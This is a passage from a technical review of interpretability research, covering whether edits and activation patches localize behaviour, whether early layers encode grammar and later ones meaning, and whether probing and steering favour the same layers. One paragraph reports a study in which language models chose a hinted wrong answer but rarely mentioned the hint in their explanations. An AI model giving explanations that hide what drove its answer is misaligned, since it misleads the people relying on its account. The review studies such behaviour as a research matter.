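One objection is that an optimized edit may add new behavior to the model instead of revealing what was already there. Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 pairs of answers, which may be enough to teach the model to answer differently. A strong enough edit could work at almost any location, even if one location has a special role. Success at random heads therefore doesn't show that the probed heads have no special role in truthfulness.

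This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make the original inference valid. If an optimized edit can write truthfulness in from almost anywhere, its success at the chosen heads isn't evidence for those heads either. At most, the objection preserves the evidence that comes from simple interventions, which use the model's own average activations and have less room to add something new. The chosen heads did do better under those interventions, but we can't tell from the experiments whether this is because they matter more or because they had better vectors.

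After optimization, intervening on the probed heads still helped slightly more than intervening on random heads on one measure, which only required the model to assign probabilities to given answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it says, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence.

Another reason for caution about the random heads is that the method, as Wang and Veitch describe it, restricts only $b$, the vector that the intervention adds. The strength $a^\top o$ can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. An intervention that writes through one random head may therefore use information about truthfulness from the other heads. Restricting $a$ as well would give a stricter test.

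The study also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one concept. Truthfulness on these questions may be unusually easy to change from any location, for example because a generally more skeptical manner already helps. One counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't guarantee the right location, but not to estimate how often such edits mislead. Wang and Veitch conclude that edits by themselves cannot provide evidence for localization, whatever the behavior. This seems right if "by themselves" means without a comparison. An edit that works at one location does provide evidence if equally good edits fail at a hundred others.

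### Dormant pathways

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that patching along such a direction can change the output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

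They explain this with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so that it always returns $x$. The value $h_3$ carries the number to the output. The value $h_1$ also contains the number but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always zero.

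For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If we patch in the activations for an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5), along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, to change $h_2$, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

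A transformer's MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a pathway in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, a sentence might mention Mary and John and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction there that appeared to carry the signal.

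The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's. At 100 percent the gap is gone, and above that the wrong name scores higher on average. For the MLP, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that the three main copying heads cannot read.

| Patch at layer 8 | Reduction of the gap | Answers flipped |
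|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the disconnected part. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without it, and patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so this is the same kind of control as Wang and Veitch's random heads.

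The same mechanism could explain why ROME works at so many layers. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is close to an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. They conclude that such an edit can activate a dormant pathway in an MLP whether or not the MLP stores the fact.

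### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

Their best argument uses the same tiny network. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal there. But the direction of $h_3$ also has a disconnected part, because a change in $h_3$ can cancel a change in $h_2$. If we remove this part and patch from 5 into 1 again, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values makes the misleading direction take the place of the genuine one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different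 components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also think the MLP direction never worked, because it flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right. The gap can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by half, but the model still chooses that name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job. Three components that each close half of the gap would together change the answer.

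The objection to the experiments on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences had new names, objects and wording.

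The two teams largely agree on the location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, patching the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70 percent of the answers as intended. Patching before the layer worked only 11 percent of the time, and patching the MLP about 4 percent, so most of the signal arrived through the layer's attention. Patching any one head in that layer had no effect, although leaving heads 6 and 10 out of the full set lowered the success rate most.

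Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is misleading. But the results from the random weights and from patching the whole MLP don't depend on that test, and both support Makelov and colleagues. Someone who ran only the trained patch and looked only at the gap could easily have reported a location in the MLP.

### Planted information

The disputes so far are hard to settle because nobody knows where the behavior is. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by planting information themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1 or 0.1 percent of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and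 trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could find the neurons whose vectors they had trained.

All five methods did much better than chance. In the version where 0.1 percent of the neurons were planted, each method could select up to 0.5 percent of all neurons. Selecting that many at random would find about 0.5 percent of the planted ones. The best method learns a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the sentence, and it found more than 80 percent of the planted neurons in three of the four models. But a method that selects the full 0.5 percent is choosing five times as many neurons as were planted, so at least four fifths of its choices are wrong. The knowledge neuron method did worse than the two mask-based methods.

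Chang and colleagues also tried the methods on passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training. They could check these results only by switching off the selected neurons. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that the best method picked lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for random neurons. It also lowered accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points. Removing one passage tended to damage related ones. For example, removing one postal address damaged others. The method may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for several addresses.

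This deletion test is harder to pass for the wrong reason than an optimized edit, because switching off neurons doesn't train anything into the model and the comparison with other passages shows whether the damage is specific. The methods ranked similarly in both tests, with the mask-based ones first, which suggests that the test with planted sentences measures something relevant to ordinary memories. But planted information is unusually easy to find because it sits in a few weights by design, and the methods recovered a larger share of the neurons when the planted set was smaller. When Chang and colleagues made the same number of deletions in a single layer of GPT-2 XL, they generally erased much less of a passage than when they spread the deletions over 47 layers. Deletions in the bottom layer were effective, but they badly damaged other passages too.

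### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark on which different methods face the same tasks. One part asks for circuits. A method ranks the connections between a model's heads and MLPs, and the benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked ones, from 0.1 percent up to all of them. Everything else receives activations from a different prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

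$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of two answers, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the behavior of the full model. The benchmark then measures how far $f$ is from 1, averaged over the circuit sizes.

On the task with Mary and John, the best methods had an average distance of at most 0.02 in each of four language models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best distance was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. So these methods find circuits that are far better than random ones. The simple argument from a successful intervention leaves out this comparison. The result shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behavior, but another circuit might be too.

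To check directly whether methods find the right connections, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit. They measured how likely a method was to rank a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The best method reached 0.81. Patching each connection exactly, the slow procedure that the faster methods approximate, reached only 0.28, although it had the lowest distance of all methods in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to use fewer examples for this procedure, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since this is one small model and even the random ranking scored 0.44. But the results do show that a method that preserves behavior well in one model won't necessarily find the right connections in another.

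The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model represents a quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Researchers replace the values of the proposed features with those from another prompt and check whether the output changes as a hypothesized algorithm predicts. DAS did best overall, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. For the position of the right answer to science questions in Gemma 2 2B, the output matched the prediction 76 percent of the time with DAS, 63 percent with neurons and 54 percent with autoencoder features, averaged across layers.

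Some hypotheses did poorly with every method. For the carried 1 in sums like 17 + 25, the best result at any layer was 46 percent in Gemma and 66 percent in Llama. Either these models don't add by carrying a 1, or the methods can't find where they do. The low scores are encouraging, since a test that always finds what researchers propose would be of little use.

Methods have improved since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB found better circuits by combining several methods and dropping components whose contribution was unstable. Methods that can learn non-linear features did substantially better at locating particular quantities. But a more flexible method can more easily create an effect of its own, so these gains need the same comparison with random locations as Wang and Veitch's optimized edits. A good score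 on MIB circuits also doesn't show where within a head or MLP the relevant computation happens. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that those circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs, which are much larger than neurons.

### A success with two explanations

An intervention can work almost perfectly without showing what information is at the location. In the digit-extraction networks that Darade and Thorat studied, patching what the output reads at the position of the digit input D changed the answer as expected, but this would have happened whether the output reads the quotient there or only D itself. The only evidence against the quotient came from the patches that failed, which were taken from problems with a different N or base B.

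They also tested when the output uses this position by blocking the output's attention to it in different layers. The probe read the quotient best after layer 2. If the output mainly used the quotient, blocking the later layers should have lowered accuracy. But accuracy stayed at 99.75 percent with layers 4 to 9 blocked and at 91.04 percent with layers 2 to 9 blocked. It fell to 35.06 percent only when they blocked layer 1 as well. The most important transfer therefore happened before the point where the probe worked best.

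Finally, Darade and Thorat used one set of problems to search for a small set of attention routes that could do the task alone, and measured accuracy on another set. Routes between about 28 percent of the possible position pairs were enough for 93.40 percent accuracy. Of the 18 pairs that appeared in any of three separately trained networks, 17 appeared in all three. None of these shared routes combined N, B and D before the output. They don't claim that the network never computes the quotient, because they didn't work out what happens at the output positions.

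### Which controls would help?

The most basic control is to intervene on random locations of the same size. If researchers intervene on 16 heads, they should also try many random sets of 16. A location that is no better than the rest will still beat all 19 of 19 random ones about 5 percent of the time, so a handful of comparisons isn't enough. The random components should also resemble the chosen ones. A head that has no effect on the model's behavior is easy to beat, so *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) recommends matching components by layer, type and general importance.

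The interventions also have to be equally strong. Wang and Veitch's first comparison didn't meet this condition because random heads received worse vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length doesn't fully solve the problem, since Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can still change the activations by different amounts. Researchers should measure and report the size of the change each intervention makes.

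A random direction can be too weak a comparison, even when it is similar in size. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert had chosen a certain wrong answer. The hint made the models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the hint when asked to explain their choice. To test whether the explanation still depended on the hint, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that represented which answer the hint had named. In one model, intervening on this direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a comparable random one, which would have looked like a success if that had been the only comparison. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect.

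Researchers also need separate data for choosing the site and for testing it, to avoid circular analysis and to catch trained directions that work only on their training examples. Eftekharizadeh also recommends never choosing a site by whether the intervention works there. Fresh data guards against chance results, but an intervention that can induce the behavior from any site will work on fresh data too. Eftekharizadeh instead picks the site by what the activations represent and fixes it before running any intervention. This method can select a site that the model doesn't use, as the probes did in Darade and Thorat's networks, but the intervention can then fail and reveal the mistake.

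## Do early layers handle grammar and later layers meaning?

Only in a loose sense. Averaged over many sentences, some grammatical information becomes readable in lower layers than some information about meaning. But grammar usually stays readable far up the network, meaning is often clearest in the middle, and the layers for the two overlap heavily. How well the expectation holds up depends on which of three claims it stands for:

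- An average ordering: over many sentences, grammar tends to become readable at lower layers than meaning.
- A division of labor: some layers work on grammar and others on meaning.
- A fixed sequence: in each sentence, the network settles the grammar first and uses the result to work out the meaning.

Suppose every layer works on both grammar and meaning, but grammatical questions tend to be easier and need slightly fewer layers. Grammar would then be resolved earlier than meaning on average, even without a division of labor between layers or a fixed sequence. Evidence for this average ordering is therefore only weak evidence for either of those.

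### A pipeline inside BERT

Older language software often analyzed text in a pipeline, a series of steps that each used the output of earlier ones. One program labeled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Another parsed the sentence, working out how its words group into phrases and depend on each other. Further programs identified who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

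Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT had learned these steps in the same order. They kept its weights fixed and trained probes for eight tasks, including the ones above. Their main results are for BERT-large, which has 24 layers. They used two measures to locate each task in the network.

The average layer, which they call the center of gravity, comes from a probe that reads a mixture of all the layers' vectors. Training also sets the share $s_\ell$ that each layer $\ell$ contributes to the mixture. The shares add up to 1, and

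$$\text{average layer} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The expected layer comes from a series of probes. One reads only layer 0, the word vectors before any processing. The next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 24. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta_\ell}$$

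For example, a probe might score 60 with layer 0 alone, 80 with layer 1 added and 84 with layer 2 added, with no gain from further layers. The expected layer is then (1 × 20 + 2 × 4) / 24, or about 1.2.

Tenney and colleagues report that, on both measures, parts of speech tended to come first, followed by phrases, dependencies between words, semantic roles and coreference, as in the pipeline. The 12-layer version of BERT showed the same general order.

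The two measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the probes improved most in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing shares were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early improvements come from easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics. In one dataset, 89 percent of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0. They also found that information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers while information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network, so even the original paper reported no separate region for meaning.

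### What an average can hide

Two tasks can have different average layers and still use almost the same layers. In a ten-layer network, a grammar probe might draw 10 percent of its mixture from each layer, which makes its average layer 5.5. A meaning probe might draw nothing from layer 1, 10 percent from each of layers 2 to 9, and 20 percent from layer 10, which makes its average layer 6.4. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that the network handles grammar first and meaning next, even though the two mixtures overlap by 90 percent.

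Averages over many sentences can also hide what happens in each one. Tenney and colleagues found that BERT often resolved individual sentences out of order. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. At higher layers they classified it as the thing being smoked, meaning defeated, and only then as an organization, the sports team. In a sentence about a broadcaster called China Today, the probes first labeled "today" as a common noun and a date, and later as part of a name, so a basic grammatical label changed after a decision that depended on it.

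Tenney and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so these examples don't show how common such revisions are. But they are evidence against a fixed sequence, and they come from the paper that established the pipeline. The researchers also call their work exploratory and warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

### Grammar in the middle

Other early studies of BERT found grammar higher up. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies and found wide agreement that grammatical information is most prominent in the middle layers. Researchers had reconstructed parse trees best from layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer model and layers 14 to 19 of the 24-layer one. Evidence on the simpler tasks conflicted. Tenney and colleagues had placed part-of-speech tagging in the early layers, while another team found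 that even this task worked best in the middle layers, but the two teams had used different sets of tasks.

Another influential study from 2019, by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, placed surface features such as sentence length in the bottom layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the top layers. Rogers and colleagues found this conclusion surprising, because scores on only one of the study's tests of meaning were highest at the last layer. Scores on three others peaked around the middle and then fell considerably.

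De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the probing with a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one. Both models roughly followed the pipeline, but part-of-speech tagging relied most on layers 5 to 9 of 12, and the results varied by part of speech. Probes recognized nouns in earlier layers than verbs. On adjectives and adverbs, the probes got worse again in the upper layers. On closed classes of words, such as pronouns, they improved until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed level. A single layer number for part-of-speech tagging therefore averages over these different patterns.

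### Depth or spread?

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the earlier conclusions statistically. In Jawahar and colleagues' data, the three grammar tasks worked best at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five meaning tasks at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Across the 15 possible pairs of a grammar task and a meaning task, the meaning task peaks later in 8, earlier in 3, and at the same layer in 4. The best layer is also an unreliable measure, since layers 6 to 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on the tense task. Some of the labels are debatable too. The study counted tense and number as meaning, but they arguably belong to grammar.

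Across Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the expected layer closely followed the order of the pipeline, with a correlation of 0.933. The average layer had a correlation of only 0.319, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). However, the sequence they described includes only five of the tasks, and the average layer may fit that sequence better than it fits the order of all eight.

Niu, Lu and Penn think the expected layer mixes up the depth of a probe's gains with their spread across layers. Suppose a grammar probe gains 20 points from layer 1 and nothing afterwards, so its expected layer is 1. A meaning probe also gains 20 points from layer 1, then one more point from each of layers 15 to 24. Its expected layer is (20 + 195) / 30, or about 7.2, although it gains nothing at layer 7 and both probes learn most from layer 1. Similarly, in the real data, six of the eight tasks improved most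 at layer 1, and the other two within the first four layers. Tasks further along the pipeline also had more evenly spread improvements, and this relationship was almost as strong as the one with the expected layer (a correlation of −0.869).

They find the evidence for the pipeline inconclusive. It fits equally well with a network that processes grammar and meaning side by side through all its layers, with meaning spread more evenly. Eight tasks are too few for these correlations to distinguish the two accounts.

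They also built their own probe, which learns which layers and words to rely on for each sentence. Over 600 measurements per task, surface features stood out in the lower layers, but grammar and meaning were almost impossible to tell apart by layer. Their rank correlation with the predicted order was only 0.134, where 1 would be a perfect match. The preferred layer varied between sentences and between training runs, while the preferred words were mostly stable. To detect tense, for instance, the probe relied on the verb at every layer. In BERT, then, token position seems to be more reliable than layer for locating this information.

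### Newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and it processes text in both directions. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) probed two Llama models that process text from left to right. In the 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two things, such as whether a deer would eat a leaf, were most readable in layers 8 to 12, and analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", in layers 10 to 15. This looks like a gradual progression from simple to abstract.

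The 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, didn't fit this pattern. Relations and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16, then became less readable before a second peak in layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that two hierarchies may run in parallel, or that the model returns to its first interpretation after taking in more context, but calls both ideas speculation. In both models, putting about 100 words of filler after the test phrase moved even simple information into deeper layers. So late layers may contain information because it comes from far back in the text, rather than because it is abstract.

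All of these tests are about meaning, so they can't show that grammar comes first. Bogdan also ran some grammar tests. Past, present and future were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, but the difference between simple and perfect tenses became more readable up to layer 14 and stayed that way. Bogdan judged these results inconclusive and mentioned them only in a footnote, while the main text describes the small model as partly supporting the hierarchy.

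Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found little sign that later layers replace grammar with meaning. They probed 25 models for a word's base form and its inflection, which for "walked" are "walk" and the past tense. In English, a simple probe identified the inflection with about 90 percent accuracy or more throughout the layers. The base form was easiest to identify in early layers and harder in later ones. Accuracy for inflection was similar in most of the other five languages, though somewhat lower in Turkish.

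The best recent support for the idea that, on average, grammar comes in earlier layers than meaning is a geometric study by Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. At every layer, they measured how similarly the model arranged the two halves of each set of pairs, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for matching nearest neighbors.

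The similarity was above 0.7 at all layers for sentences with the same grammar. For paraphrases, it was low at first, high in the central layers, and lower again at the last layer. Acevedo and colleagues say that this partially confirms the pipeline. Meaning became salient later than grammar, but grammar remained salient throughout.

Part of this order may come from the comparison itself. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech match position by position, so the network needs little processing to represent them similarly. Paraphrases use different words in a different order, so their representations almost have to differ in the early layers. An early layer could therefore be processing meaning and still score low on the paraphrase comparison.

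The study also found that information about grammar and meaning is partly separable. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages and removed the direction of this average from the sentence's own vector. This made paraphrases less similar but hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same grammar. But this doesn't show that grammar and meaning are handled in different layers, because a single layer can represent both in different directions.

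### Words that act like magnets

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, present a new pattern as support for the pipeline, although Penn had co-written the 2022 critique. They call a token a magnet if the angle between its vector and another token's vector predicts how long the other vector is. Vectors that point in a similar direction to the magnet's tend to be short if the magnet is "repelling" and long if it is "attracting". In five models, from BERT to a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words, such as "the" and "was". This pattern weakened in later layers. Liu and colleagues interpret this as early layers handling grammar and later layers handling meaning.

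The pattern avoids one problem with probes, since it involves no classifier that could learn the task on its own. But whether a word is a function word depends mostly on the word itself, and the model has this information before the first layer. The model can therefore treat "the" differently from "fox" in layer 1 without analyzing the sentence's grammar there.

To test whether magnets matter, they fine-tuned BERT for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether a review is positive. They then set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after zeroing the vectors of the same number of random tokens.

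| Tokens set to zero | Tagging: magnets | Tagging: random | Sentiment: magnets | Sentiment: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| Repelling magnets, layer 3 | 42.7% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| Attracting magnets, layer 10 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.1% | 91.7% |
| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | 90.2% | 92.9% | 69.6% | 90.4% |

The differences are large, but the experiment changed the layer and the kind of token together. The early magnets are mostly function words, which help to identify the parts of speech around them but contribute little to whether a review is positive. The late magnets include words like "stunning", which contribute more to whether a review is positive but help little with parts of speech. Removing function words might hurt tagging most at any layer where the removal still had an effect. Removing the same words at every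 layer could separate the two explanations. The researchers didn't remove any magnets in the middle layers, because these have few strong ones, and they ran the removal experiment only on BERT.

### Readable grammar and grammatical behavior

The claim that early layers handle grammar and later layers handle meaning is about what layers do, but most of the evidence so far is about what researchers can read from them. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested how well the two match. In 32 models, they trained probes to reconstruct parse trees. The probes usually worked best in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. They then gave the models pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checked whether the models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

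Models whose grammar was easier for probes to read were not clearly better on the benchmark. Syntax probe accuracy explained at most about 5 percent of the differences in overall performance between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any of the three types of probe. Two types did predict performance on words like "himself" and "herself". But a control probe, trained on word similarity rather than grammar, predicted performance on irregular word forms, so isolated correlations like these may mean little.

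Agarwal and colleagues also tested difficult sentences, including some where the verb must agree with a distant subject. In three of four test sets, the probe's success at finding the crucial link between words matched the model's success in only 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models. With 32 models, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship, and they didn't intervene on any layer. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to assume that a model processes grammar in the layer where a parse tree is most readable.

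Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who will leave, although "Mary" is closer to the verb. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe identified the right person every time, but the model chose the right paraphrase only 58 percent of the time. The test used only 24 such sentences, in three languages, and the probe's score is its best across all layers and several combinations of words, so the true gap is probably smaller.

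### Removing and swapping layers

Researchers can test whether layers work in a fixed sequence, without using probes, by removing or reordering them. If layer 10 parsed the sentence and layer 11 depended on the result, running layer 11 first should make the model's predictions much worse. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran such tests on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighboring layers, and measured how well the models still predicted the next token.

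The models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy when a layer was deleted or two neighboring layers were swapped. The harm from a swap depended on which layers changed places. Swapping two neighboring layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one, but swapping the last two was catastrophic in the Pythia models, as was interfering with the first layer in all the models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected predictions.

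The results of removing and swapping layers are evidence against a strict chain in which each layer needs the previous layer's finished output. They are weaker evidence against a rough order, because swapping layers 10 and 11 leaves both after layer 5 and before layer 25. Other layers may also compensate for a missing one, and many next tokens are easy to predict without carefully analyzing the sentence.

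Lad and colleagues propose four stages in a rough order. The model first combines neighboring tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidates for the next token, and finally sharpens its prediction. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say that several stages can happen at once. Grammar and meaning are not separate stages. The paper says that features become more abstract during the second stage, moving from grammar toward meaning, but it cites earlier studies for this, including work on the BERT pipeline, and its layer experiments don't test the claim independently.

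Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked which later layers depend on an earlier one. Working mostly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school math problems, they skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although it still affected the prediction of the current token. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token prediction.

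If this holds for ordinary text, the network processes meaning mostly before or around the middle layers, which fits Acevedo and colleagues' finding that meaning is clearest in the central layers. The claim that later layers handle meaning would then be wrong for much of the upper half, at least if meaning includes information the model must store for later tokens.

They also tested whether problems with more steps use more layers. A layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, so if the model solved a problem step by step within one pass, later steps should happen in later layers. They found no sign of this. In a simple calculation, the numbers for the first and last steps all mattered until about the middle of the network, and harder math problems didn't shift the important layers upward. By the same reasoning, if the model had to finish parsing a sentence before working on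 its meaning, it should work out the meaning of harder-to-parse sentences in later layers.

Some layers do build directly on earlier ones. When the team removed one layer's output from the input of a later one, they found strong effects for scattered pairs of layers, as one would expect from circuits such as induction heads. So the network does perform some steps in sequence, but not every sentence necessarily goes through them.

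The experiments by Lad and colleagues and by Csordás and colleagues didn't compare grammar with meaning. A direct test would delete each layer in turn and measure how often the model then assigns a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one, and how often it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical but absurd sentence than to a sensible one. The two sets of sentences would have to be equally difficult for the intact model. If deleting early layers mostly harmed grammar and deleting later ones mostly harmed meaning, this would be much better evidence for a division of labor than a difference in average layers.

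## Is the best layer for reading a concept also the best for steering it?

The best layer for reading a concept is often not the best for steering it. A probe can usually read a concept such as truthfulness or sentiment about equally well from a little before the middle of the network almost to the end, so the layer where the probe does best is weak evidence about where to intervene. How well steering works depends much more on the layer, and the best layer varies with the concept, the model and the measure of success.

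Researchers rely on two expectations when choosing a layer. The first is that the middle layers are the best place to handle abstract concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes steering at the middle layer as the standard heuristic. The second, rarely stated, is that the layer where a probe reads best is also the layer to steer. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) chose layer 9 of 32 to steer how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rates the emotions in a story, because their probes worked about best there. The two expectations lead to the same choice of layer only if probes work best in the middle.

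### Formed, readable, changeable

Suppose a 32-layer model computes at layer 12 that a review is negative. The residual stream carries this result forward, so a probe may still read it at layer 28. Steering works over a narrower range of layers. If layers 13 to 20 use the result to shape the reply, a vector added at layer 28 comes too late to affect them. A vector added at layer 3 may come too early, because layer 12 will still add its own result, which may outweigh the change.

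On this account, probe accuracy should rise across layers and then level off, while the steering effect should rise and then fall. Once accuracy levels off, which layer scores highest depends on small chance differences in the data.

A probe can also succeed before the model has computed the answer. Billa gave the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A probe containing a small neural network predicted the correct next word more than half the time at layer 1 and 91 percent of the time at layer 5. But when Billa applied the model's own output matrix to the activations, a method called the logit lens, the correct word was never the top prediction before layer 18. Perhaps the activations at layer 5 show only that the list ended in "Wednesday", and the probe itself has learned which word comes next.

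Successful steering also doesn't show that a concept forms at the steered layer, since Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by steering randomly chosen attention heads.

### Truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. Sadeghi and Becker probed and steered three models at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through the network. Their probes distinguished true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops.

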